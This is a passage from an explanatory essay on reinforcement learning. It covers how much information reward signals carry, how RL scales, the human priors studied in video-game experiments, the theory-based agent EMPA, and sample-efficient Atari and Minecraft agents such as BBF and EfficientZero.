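Part of the 15-point gain may come from how the researchers measured the untrained model. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after RL adjusted 13 numbers, a gain of less than 4 points. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain when RL could change every weight, which brought the score to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mostly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. The result also depends on the base model. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable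 numbers as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used compression to show that such gains aren't memorised answers. If an update fits into C bits and training used m prompts, then with high probability its accuracy on new prompts of the same kind is at most about

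√(0.35 C / m)

below its accuracy in training. With 500,000 prompts and an update of 1.8 kilobytes, the difference is about 10 percentage points. Their method produced updates of a few kilobytes, according to Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), and these kept 84–97% of the accuracy of much larger ones. The guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's measured accuracy in all four areas they tested, which included maths and programming.

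A small update can still take a lot of computation to find. Zhu, Alur and Kang first trained a larger update by RL and then distilled it, training a small version to imitate the large one's outputs token by token. When they trained the small version directly by RL, the guarantees were about 15% weaker.

### Bits of unequal value

A reward is always about the task, while much of the information in pretraining text is about something else. Ord himself gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Even a few bits can matter a lot if they are about the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing the best of N finished training runs adds at most log₂ N bits of information about what counts as correct. Choosing among eight runs therefore adds at most 3 bits, but the best run may score far higher than the others.

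Millidge credits the bits argument to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He found it convincing at first, but now thinks this difference in value explains why RL works anyway. In pretraining, he argues, the signal about any one task gets lost among the gradients for predicting everything else, whereas in RL every gradient concerns success. This would explain why a short run can achieve so much. For example, Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a large gain after 1,480 RL updates to reasoning. Millidge's argument would also explain why RL works best on a strong base model, which is only a few bits away from the behaviour that developers want. An agent that starts from random weights has to learn to see and act from the same rewards, and Millidge thinks this agent really is short of information.

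He also claims that supervised training on the responses generated during RL works less well than RL itself, but a later experiment found otherwise. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every response that a 1.7-billion-weight model generated during 1,000 steps of RL. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate all the responses, including the wrong ones, in their original order and without any rewards. With one update per batch, the copy's learning curve stayed within about a percentage point of the original's on average.

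The copy also came within one percentage point of the original's final performance on each of three benchmarks when it trained repeatedly on only the last of the 1,000 batches, about 4,000 responses. On a set of logic puzzles, the base model had scored 72 points below the original. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get within one point on GSM8K.

This is consistent with the lock example. RL needed up to 4 million rewards to find a better policy, but a model could then learn that policy quickly by imitating its responses, because every token carried information about it. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computing in RL goes into finding better responses to learn from. The experiment doesn't show that imitation could have found those responses, since RL had produced every improvement in the saved data.

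Counting bits also leaves out the computation needed to work out what follows from existing knowledge. A program that knows the rules of chess could in principle calculate the best move in every position, so strictly, the result of a game gives it no new information about chess. It still learns from playing because the calculation is far too long to carry out. The same applies to a maths problem whose answer follows from the question.

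### Learning from more than the final reward

Schulman limits his one-bit claim to policy gradients. An agent with a world model can learn from every observation, including those in failed episodes. A coding agent whose program crashes gets a reward of 0, but it also gets an error message that may show the faulty line. The proof doesn't count that information because the reward is its only unknown.

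Designers can also give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. In distillation, a teacher gives the learner feedback on every token, so the information grows with the length of the response. According to *SRPO* (2026), methods of this kind match RL from a final reward with 10 to 100 times fewer updates. If learning were simply proportional to the number of bits, the saving would be larger, with thousands of times fewer updates for responses thousands of tokens long.

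AlphaZero gets detailed feedback without a teacher. It searches ahead at every position, and its network learns to imitate the probabilities that the search assigned to the moves. A 200-move game provides 200 sets of these probabilities to learn from, along with the final result. The network can therefore learn far more than one bit per game from self-play.

A learned value function, often called a critic, can also provide feedback before an episode ends. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared PPO, which trains a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, in more than 1,200 training runs on robot-style control, maths and computer-terminal tasks. PPO generally did better when each update used few episodes. GRPO caught up as the number of episodes per update grew, but it needed more of them on longer and more complex tasks. When compute was limited, the critic could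 save enough episodes to offset the compute used to train it. When compute was plentiful, GRPO could match PPO while using less of it. A critic is therefore most useful when experience is scarce, as it is for a robot.

### Does RL scale badly?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord also argues from published results that performance improves slowly as developers use more computing for RL. He compares two charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning model o1. In one, using 100 times as much computing to answer each question raised the score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second line is about half as steep, so Ord calculates that RL would need 10,000 times the computing to go from 20% to 80%. This roughly matches the training curves for o1 and its successor o3, in which the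 score rose from 26% to 88% as training computing increased 10,000-fold.

Ord combines this with earlier estimates of how answering time trades off against pretraining, and concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, would take a million times as much RL. The early gains required little extra computing only because RL began as a tiny part of the total. If RL rises from 1% of pretraining computing to 10%, total computing goes up by about 9%. Once RL uses as much computing as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large.

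Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that giving a model more time to answer is often more efficient than giving it more RL, but questions the figure of 10,000. That figure rests on slopes read from a few points on company charts, and the slope depends on the algorithm. In one study of RL scaling, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. Epoch AI also expects that developers have made RL more efficient since those models, partly through better and more varied training tasks.

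Ord describes the poor scaling as consistent with the small number of bits per token, but a low rate of information doesn't by itself produce a shallow slope. Suppose performance is a + b log C, where C is the amount of computing. If RL needs k times as much computing for the same result, its performance is

a + b log(C/k) = a + b log C − b log k.

The last term is a constant, so the line moves down and its slope is still b. Even if k is 10,000, a tenfold increase in computing brings the same improvement as before.

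The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. This can happen if responses get longer, as they did in Schulman's experiments. If response length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute yields only 10 times the episodes. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of episodes, the slope is half as steep. Longer responses could explain some of the effect, but Ord's estimate of a million-fold increase implies a slope only a third of pretraining's.

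Researchers have since fitted curves directly to RL runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a straight line in the logarithm of computing used with an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. Both fit the data closely. Their predictions for maths were reliable up to twice the computing used to fit them, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Ord's estimate requires the trend to hold over a million-fold increase in computing.

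## What knowledge lets people learn a new game in minutes?

An unfamiliar video game may reward a player only once, at the end, yet people still finish simple games in minutes. To find out what knowledge they use, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed how a game looked while keeping its underlying structure the same.

In one experiment, 40 people played a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. They had no instructions and didn't know at first which figure they controlled. On average they finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 action inputs. The researchers then redrew the game so that nobody could recognise the princess, the ladders or the fire. Another 40 people played this version and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A curiosity-driven RL agent, which earned extra reward for reaching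 situations it couldn't yet predict, needed about 4 million inputs for either version. More standard algorithms were too slow to finish.

### One game in several disguises

For the main experiments, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game. The player has to collect a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders between platforms and avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. The only reward comes at the door, and dying sends the player back to the start. Every version of the game had the same layout and shortest route. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one.

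| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Semantics masked | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Affordances masked | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Semantics reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Similarity masked | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All four object priors masked | 20 | 40 |

Semantics here means knowing what a thing is. To mask it, the researchers replaced the key, door, enemy, spikes and ladders with plain coloured blocks. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. People had evidently worked out from the pictures what would earn the reward. In the reversed version, coins and ice cream replaced the enemy and the spikes, while the key and the door looked dangerous. Players took longer with these false cues than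 with the plain blocks.

An affordance is something an object lets you do. You can stand on a platform, climb a ladder and move through empty space. The researchers hid these affordances by filling the empty space with textures that resembled platforms and ladders, but left the key, the door and the enemies visible.

Once players of that version found a texture they could stand on, they could look for it elsewhere. The similarity version prevented this by giving every platform and ladder a different appearance. Players could not apply what they learned at the bottom of the screen to the rest of the climb, and they were still exploring slowly near the top.

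Plain blocks also give a player something to aim for, because they stand out from the background. The researchers hid the objects by covering every space along the platforms with a coloured block. Most of the blocks did nothing, so players couldn't tell which places were worth visiting.

Two other changes did not alter the pictures. Turning the whole game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

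When all four object priors were masked, players visited about nine times as many distinct states as in the original game, and their paths looked almost random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many people quit that the researchers raised the pay from \$1 to \$2.25. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because it leaves out people who gave up and because nobody could play for more than 30 minutes.

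### Which knowledge matters most?

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors, such as the importance of objects and the expectation that similar things behave alike, matter more than specific facts about keys and ladders. The raw times fit this ranking, but some versions of the game added a new mask to an earlier version. The version with hidden objects also had no semantics, and the version without similarity also had no affordances. Comparing each version with the one it built on gives a different result.

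| Knowledge masked | Minutes before | Minutes after | Minutes added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Affordances | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Similarity | 4.7 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects | 4.3 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Objects still rank first by minutes added, but only narrowly. The specific knowledge matters more when measured by ratio. The experiment is good evidence that people rely on all four kinds of knowledge, but much weaker evidence for their order of importance.

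The four kinds of knowledge also seem to support one another. The version with all the masks would take 13.5 minutes if each mask added its own minutes, and about 32 if each multiplied the time by its own ratio. The measured time was 20 minutes, which is between the two and probably an underestimate.

The disguised games might also have been harder simply because they were more cluttered. To check, the researchers made the same four changes to the small game, since the larger one was too hard for any agent they had, and trained the curiosity-driven agent on each version. Masking semantics, objects or affordances made no significant difference over five successful runs per version, because the agent had no prior knowledge of things like keys for the masking to remove.

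Masking similarity, however, nearly doubled the number of interactions the agent needed. Dubey and colleagues think this is because the agent's convolutional network applies what it learns about one platform to others that look the same. When the platforms all look different, it has to learn about each separately. If they are right, the agent did have one of the human priors, because its designers built it into the architecture. The experiment doesn't settle this, since it didn't test a network without convolutions and the extra clutter could account for some of the slowdown.

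These object priors are only part of what people know. In the redrawn small game, people still needed about 600 times fewer inputs than the agent. They still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually moves you left, that games have goals, and that moving up and to the right often counts as progress. The researchers removed more of this knowledge by reversing gravity and scrambling the keys in a game that already masked the object priors. They had extreme difficulty finishing it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

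### When knowledge gets in the way

Dubey and colleagues also built a game in which a reasonable assumption lowers the player's reward. The screen shows a robot and a princess, and the space around them looks empty but contains hidden rewards. The thirty people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it came across the hidden rewards on the way.

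The players' wrong prior gave almost no chance to the actions that would have led to reward. A prior like this can keep an agent from ever opening the combination lock. The researchers designed the game to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often such assumptions fail, and walking up to the princess is a good idea in most games that have one.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Human-level but not human-like* that a picture can be worse than no picture. People finished a game that showed only their own position much faster than one with a full screen on which their visual priors were useless. A deep RL algorithm also solved a game faster when it received only its location rather than a picture. Nothing in that game moved on its own, so the algorithm had to learn to interpret a lot of visual detail that it mostly didn't need.

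### A program that works out the rules

If knowledge of objects and their behaviour explains how fast people learn, a program with similar knowledge should learn about as fast. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent. The paper calls its approach theory-based RL, after the "intuitive theories" that psychologists think people use to understand the world in terms of objects, causes and goals.

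EMPA describes each game in a subset of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which people wrote for games of this type. A description has three parts:

- **Objects.** Each class of object has a way of moving. It may stay still, drift at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or avoid another class.
- **Interactions.** Rules state what happens when objects of two classes touch. EMPA considers 14 kinds of effect, such as destroying an object, picking it up or teleporting it.
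- **Endings.** The player wins or loses when the number of objects in some class reaches zero. For example, the player might win when no diamonds remain.

With ten classes of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games, so it takes about 125 bits to single one out. EMPA does this by Bayesian inference, which scores each possible description by how well it predicts what has happened so far:

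p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ),

where θ is a description, s the sequence of observed states and a the sequence of actions. Before play starts, EMPA treats every description as equally likely, so p(θ) is the same for all of them. Its prior knowledge lies in which descriptions the language can express at all.

EMPA can work out the parts of a game separately, so it doesn't have to score 10³⁷ complete games. How an object moves when it touches nothing depends only on its class, and the result of a contact depends only on the two classes involved. One contact is usually enough to find the rule for that pair. If all 14 effects were equally likely, seeing one would provide 3.8 bits of information, whether or not it earned a reward. When a later contact breaks the rule, EMPA adds the simplest condition that explains the exception, for example, that a door blocks only a player without a key.

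Since contacts are so informative, EMPA seeks them out. It makes a goal of every pair of classes it hasn't yet seen touch, and ten classes make 45 pairs of different classes. It will plan a long route just to find out what happens when it bumps into something. After it picks up a key, its own contacts become goals again, because the door may now behave differently. This is directed exploration, as in the lock with a visible corridor, except that EMPA tracks pairs of classes instead of individual situations. What it learns about one door therefore applies to every door of that class, including those on later levels.

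EMPA chooses actions by running its best current description of the game as a simulator and searching for a sequence that leads to a goal. It favours sequences that make partial progress, such as collecting one of several diamonds or getting closer to the nearest one. A search for a long plan starts with a limit of 1,000 imagined states, and the limit doubles when searches keep failing. EMPA needs less experience partly because it does a lot of computing, and the researchers allowed it up to 24 hours of running time per game.

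### Ninety games against people

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, each with four to six levels. They started with 27 games, 17 of them from an existing AI competition, and made variants by changing the objects or the rules. Twenty people played each game. The objects appeared as plain blocks, with colours assigned at random for each person. Players therefore couldn't tell what an object was by looking at it, much as in the masked version of Dubey's game, yet they generally finished within 1,000 actions. They must have relied heavily on general expectations about how objects behave.

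The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

In one of the games, Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so its efficiency was at least 0.005 (1 × 5/1,000). Double DQN, a refinement of the Atari algorithm DQN, took 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and did not win a third within a million steps. Its efficiency was at most 0.0000032 (0.4 × 2/250,000), more than 1,500 times lower than EMPA's.

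EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on roughly two-thirds of the games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, whereas people and EMPA needed a handful of contacts.

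A tenfold range in either direction is wide, so the result shows that EMPA learns on the same scale as people without matching them game by game. The comparison with Double DQN was also lopsided, because in its best configuration the algorithm reduced its random actions gradually over 100,000 steps and was still acting almost at random when most people had finished. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they included deep RL only to estimate how much human-like knowledge could help. But a newer agent that learns a world model, EfficientZero V2, also needed orders of magnitude more experience than people when Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 12 games of the same family in *Reason to Play*.

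The language of rules isn't enough by itself. With ε-greedy exploration in place of its search for untested contacts, EMPA failed at many games, about as often as Double DQN. It could still have inferred the rules from the right observations, but it rarely made those observations by chance in games where the player first has to fetch a key or cross a busy road.

### How much did EMPA already know?

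EMPA didn't have to learn to recognize objects, because its input was a list of objects with their positions and contacts. The deep RL agents worked from images. People also played from a screen, but adults have had years of practice at picking out objects, so the list is a reasonable substitute for human eyesight. It still makes the comparison between learning algorithms unfair, because the experiment doesn't show how much of EMPA's advantage over Double DQN comes from being given the objects and how much comes from reasoning about them.

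A more serious objection is that people had written the games in the same language EMPA used to describe them. Its 10³⁷ possible descriptions cover only a tiny part of what could happen on a screen. They exclude, for example, effects at a distance and goals that can't be expressed as counts of objects. EMPA also knew from the start which object it controlled, what that object could shoot and which objects were walls. Tsividis and colleagues say it could have learned these facts with more computation. They leave open whether the method would work as well in a world that its language describes less well.

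The same objection applies to people up to a point, since designers make video games for players who expect objects, enemies and goals. People also had some knowledge that EMPA lacked, since they expect a game to have one way of winning and repeat it once they find it, while EMPA may go on looking for others. But people had to react in real time, while the game waited for EMPA to choose each action.

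*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), which two of EMPA's designers co-wrote, points out that researchers using theory-based RL end up designing the set of possible theories by hand for each new domain. It adds that EMPA's language covers only simple collisions and that EMPA's planning is too slow for complex games. The paper's own system, TheoryCoder, uses a language model to write a game's rules as a Python program and to revise the program when its predictions fail. Python can express almost any rule, and the language model's pretraining replaces some of the hand-built knowledge. TheoryCoder still starts with general concepts such as "move to", which it doesn't learn, and the paper says that it reduces hand design without removing it. *Language and Experience* (2025) extends theory-based RL by letting an agent infer the rules from verbal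 guidance as well as from play.

In the tests by Botos and colleagues, EMPA solved 64% of levels and people solved 75%. Several pretrained language models, which had no hand-built rules, discovered how to win about as quickly as people did. EMPA is best taken as showing that this kind of knowledge is enough to learn suitable games at a human pace. It doesn't explain how an agent, or a child, could acquire that knowledge.

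### What infants know

Some of this knowledge appears very early in life. According to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2013), young infants expect objects to keep existing and to move when something touches them, but have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023), she argues for six systems of "core knowledge", each for a particular domain. EMPA draws on this research, and its assumption that events happen only through contact is close to what Spelke reports about infants.

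Dubey and colleagues suggest that the priors that matter most in their game are also the ones children acquire first. By their reading of the research, infants have a primitive notion of objects at about 2 months and group things by similarity at 3 to 5 months. Children can tell a step from a cliff at about 18 months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately at 18 to 24 months.

The match is suggestive, but it rests on very little data. Hiding objects and masking similarity led to almost the same finishing times, and the times for masking semantics and masking affordances didn't differ significantly either. In effect, there are two important priors and two less important ones, so the two early priors would be the two important ones by chance one time in six. The order also reverses if importance is measured by the ratio by which each mask slowed people down.

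The ages are also uncertain because they depend on what researchers count as having the knowledge. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, place a change in object recognition at 18 to 24 months, but they mean the ability to recognise common things from a bare outline of their shape. Brain scans indicate that infants have some knowledge of categories much earlier. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, showed 101 two-month-olds pictures from 12 categories. Pictures from the same category produced similar patterns of activity in a part of the brain that adults use to recognise objects, even after the researchers allowed for similarities in size, shape and colour. Infants may not yet be able to use these patterns to guide behaviour, but the patterns weaken the claim that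 knowledge of categories comes long after knowledge of objects.

The age at which babies first show some knowledge doesn't prove whether it is innate, since they may have learned it early or may show it late for lack of practice. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in a child. Experience clearly matters for affordances. Babies who have just begun to crawl will go over the edge of a bed, and *The role of locomotion in psychological development* attributes their later wariness of heights largely to experience moving around. The categories that O'Doherty and colleagues found in two-month-olds could also come from experience, because the infants' brain patterns resembled those in a deep neural network, which has to learn its categories from images.

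## How little experience can an agent with no prior knowledge manage on?

An agent that starts from random weights, with no built-in knowledge of objects, can now match a human tester's score on many Atari games after about two hours of play. In 2015, DQN needed hundreds of hours. Most of the improvement came from learning more from each frame.

### From 925 hours to two

DQN's 200 million frames amount to about 925 hours of play per game, as Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Since 2019, researchers have often used a much lower limit, called Atari 100k, which gives the agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent plays each game for 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes. That is a five-hundredth of DQN's play time and about as much practice as the human tester had.

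Researchers report results as human-normalised scores, with random play at 0 and the tester at 1:

(agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score).

The table shows three ways of averaging this score over the 26 games. The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of all training runs and averages the rest.

| Agent | Frames per game | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
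|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 2.20 | 0.96 | – |
| SimPLe (2019) | 400,000 | 0.44 | 0.14 | – |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 400,000 | 1.95 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| BBF (2023) | 400,000 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 400,000 | 2.43 | 1.29 | about 1.26 |
| Stabilised Q-learning (2026) | 400,000 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the tester on both mean and median score with two hours of play. It learns a model of the game and plans with it. BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar level without planning. The paper reports that BBF trains in 10 hours on one processor core and half a graphics chip, while EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours on about 512 cores and four graphics chips.

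*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported the highest mean and median in the table. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still described EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. The last row comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which claims the best median and interquartile mean but leaves both EfficientZero agents out of its comparison.

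Wang and colleagues gave no interquartile mean, so the 1.26 is an estimate from their average score in each game. The same calculation gives 1.08 for BBF, close to the official 1.05. The game scores in Wang and colleagues' table also imply a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from the figures they report. On this evidence, the record has not improved since 2024.

### What counts as human level?

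A few easy games can dominate the mean. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points, the tester 30.5 and BBF 370.6, so BBF's normalised score is 12.8. Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull together account for 57% of BBF's mean. Without these four games, its mean falls from 2.25 over 26 games to 1.14 over 22.

The median has the opposite fault, since an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. It also varies a lot between sets of training runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five agents 100 times each on every game and found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs. Most papers had used three or five, so few that a worse agent can appear to beat a better one.

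EfficientZero has a higher median than BBF but a lower mean, so their ranking depends on the measure. Their interquartile means differ by only 0.025, and EfficientZero's figures come from three runs per game, so it is safer to call them equal.

An agent with an interquartile mean above 1 can still be worse than a person at some games. BBF beat the human tester on 12 of the 26 games, and EfficientZero did so on 14. The best human players also score far higher than the tester. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average human world record on Atari games at 1,230 times the tester's normalised score, although a few extreme games inflate that average too.

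### Using each frame more than once

DQN and BBF both use Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s. Each update moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Each estimate therefore depends on the one after it, and information about a reward moves back one step at a time.

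Suppose a reward lies at the end of a 20-step corridor. An agent that learns only from its current step has to walk the corridor about 20 times before it raises its estimate of the first step's value. If it stores the first trip in a memory called a replay buffer and replays it 20 times, one trip is enough.

The replay ratio is the number of updates per action. DQN's is 0.25, so it would make 25,000 updates in 100,000 actions. BBF's is 8, which gives 800,000 updates from the same number of actions.

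Raising this ratio accounts for much of what some newer methods achieved. SimPLe learned to predict the game's next frames and trained on its own predictions, with 800,000 imagined steps for every 6,400 real ones. In *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, Kielak (2020) suspected that the extra updates mattered more than the imagined frames. He took Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and raised its replay ratio from 0.25 to 8. Rainbow then beat SimPLe on 13 of the 26 games and lost on the other 13. It trained in under a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

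More updates also make the network fit its early experience too closely and become slow to learn anything new. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* traces part of this problem to a few weights that grow much larger than the rest of their layer, and do so faster at higher replay ratios.

BBF deals with this problem by partly resetting its network every 40,000 updates, or about 20 times in a training run. It replaces the weights in the final layers with random ones and moves those in the earlier, image-processing layers halfway towards random values. It keeps the replay buffer, so the network can quickly relearn from everything the agent has seen without favouring the earliest frames.

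After each reset, BBF also changes how many steps of actual rewards its targets add up before using an estimate for the rest. The number starts at ten and falls to three over the next 10,000 updates. Longer targets spread information about a reward to earlier steps faster, but shorter ones are more accurate in the end. Schwarzer and colleagues found that lowering the number this way worked much better than fixing it at either ten or three.

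### Why a bigger network can do worse

Resets also made it possible to use larger networks. BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times the standard width, compared with five layers in total for DQN's. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, performance collapsed, whereas BBF kept improving up to about four times the standard width. Murphy ranks the larger network as BBF's most important component, followed by the replay ratio and the resets. But the ranking doesn't measure each component's separate contribution, since the larger network helps only in combination with other changes.

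There is a limit even with resets. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, made BBF's network five times wider again, and the interquartile mean fell from 0.84 to 0.72. They then used a similar number of weights to build five separate BBF networks and averaged their estimates. This raised the score to 0.96. (They ran everything at a replay ratio of 2 to save computing, so these scores aren't comparable with BBF's 1.05.)

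Averaging helps because the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are noisy, the highest is often too high by accident, and the next update copies the error to the estimate for the previous state. Five networks are unlikely to have the same error. The improvement took about eight times as much computing as a single BBF, which is worthwhile only if experience is hard to get.

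### Predicting what comes next

Self-prediction lets an agent learn even from screens that bring no reward. The network turns each screen into a list of numbers, called a representation, and learns to predict the next screen's representation from the current one and the agent's action.

EfficientZero built on MuZero, which learned a model of the game and searched ahead in it. MuZero trained its model only to predict rewards, values and good actions. Given two hours of play, MuZero had a median score of just 0.23. Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero and then removed each in turn.

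| Version of EfficientZero | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Without self-prediction | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Without predicting total reward over several steps | 1.48 | 0.55 |
| Without correcting for old experience | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Self-prediction mattered most. To see why, Ye and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the screen from the model's predicted states. The reconstructions were recognisable several steps ahead only when the model was trained with self-prediction. Without it, the search had been planning from predictions that bore little relation to the real game.

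The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps, because the exact timing of a reward is hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. The third change is needed because an earlier, worse version of the agent played the stored games. For old experience, EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards and estimates the rest by searching with its current policy.

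BBF has no search, but it also uses self-prediction, and Schwarzer and colleagues report that performance dropped substantially when they removed self-prediction. They note that an earlier study found no benefit from this kind of learning, so the benefit may depend on the rest of the agent.

Data augmentation is a simpler way to get more from a frame. The agent trains on slightly altered copies of each screen, for example shifted by a few pixels, and learns to give them the same values. DrQ, which added this to an existing algorithm, has an interquartile mean of 0.28. DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data, has 0.18. The two also differ in other settings, so augmentation may not account for the whole difference. Augmentation also relies on human knowledge that a small shift of the picture doesn't change what a player should do.

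### What a model adds to memory

If replaying old experience works so well, it isn't obvious why an agent should learn a world model. The replay buffer is already a perfect record of everything that happened, and a model can only add predictions that may be wrong.

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a learned model can make better use of limited experience than replay. An agent once crossed a stream on a fallen tree and found food. Another time, it pushed over a rotten tree and gained nothing. Now it sees a rotten tree beside a stream, with food on the far bank. Replaying the two memories is unlikely to help, because the agent has never pushed a tree in this situation and neither memory gives it a reason to. A model that has learned what pushing does to trees can predict that this one would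 fall and form a bridge.

A general version of this result has also been proved. Of the value functions that are possible before the agent has seen any data, learning a model first rules out at least as many as learning values directly from the same data, and sometimes more. There is no advantage if the model treats every state as unrelated to every other, because then it can't predict what happens in situations that aren't in the data.

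One test of the idea used mazes of nine cells. The agents all trained on every one-wall maze and on limited data from the two-wall test mazes. When the test-maze data covered only the route to the goal, DQN with replay failed to learn the correct moves, while the agents with models succeeded. When it covered only the cell farthest from the goal, an agent that simulated ten steps ahead still succeeded, but one that simulated a single step failed. With no data from the test mazes, every agent failed.

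A model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead, so most agents imagine only short stretches. The Dreamer agents train inside their models on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. EfficientZero V2 instead searches through only 32 imagined states to choose a robot's movement. Wang and colleagues found that it did better than DreamerV3, the 2023 version of Dreamer, on 50 of 66 Atari and simulated robot tasks with limited data, but that the gap narrowed when the agents had more data.

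### Three routes to a diamond

Finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes much longer than scoring a point in Pong, because the player first has to gather wood, make planks, sticks and a crafting table, and eventually make an iron pickaxe. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists 12 items in the sequence. Three well-known agents reached the diamond with very different amounts of practice and human help.

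| Agent | Practice in the game | Human data | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 100 million steps, about 58 days of play | None | A reward for each new item; faster digging; single commands for crafting |
| VPT (2022) | Over a million ten-minute episodes | About 70,000 hours of online video and 2,000 hours of recorded play | Rewards for items along the way |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | None | About 2,500 hours of recorded play | Labels for the items that players obtained |

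DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but two changes to the task made the search much shorter. The agent got a reward for each item on the way to a diamond, which guided it as the buzzes do in the lock example. Blocks also broke faster than in the ordinary game, where a player has to hold down a button for several seconds to break one. An agent that picks actions at random will rarely do that.

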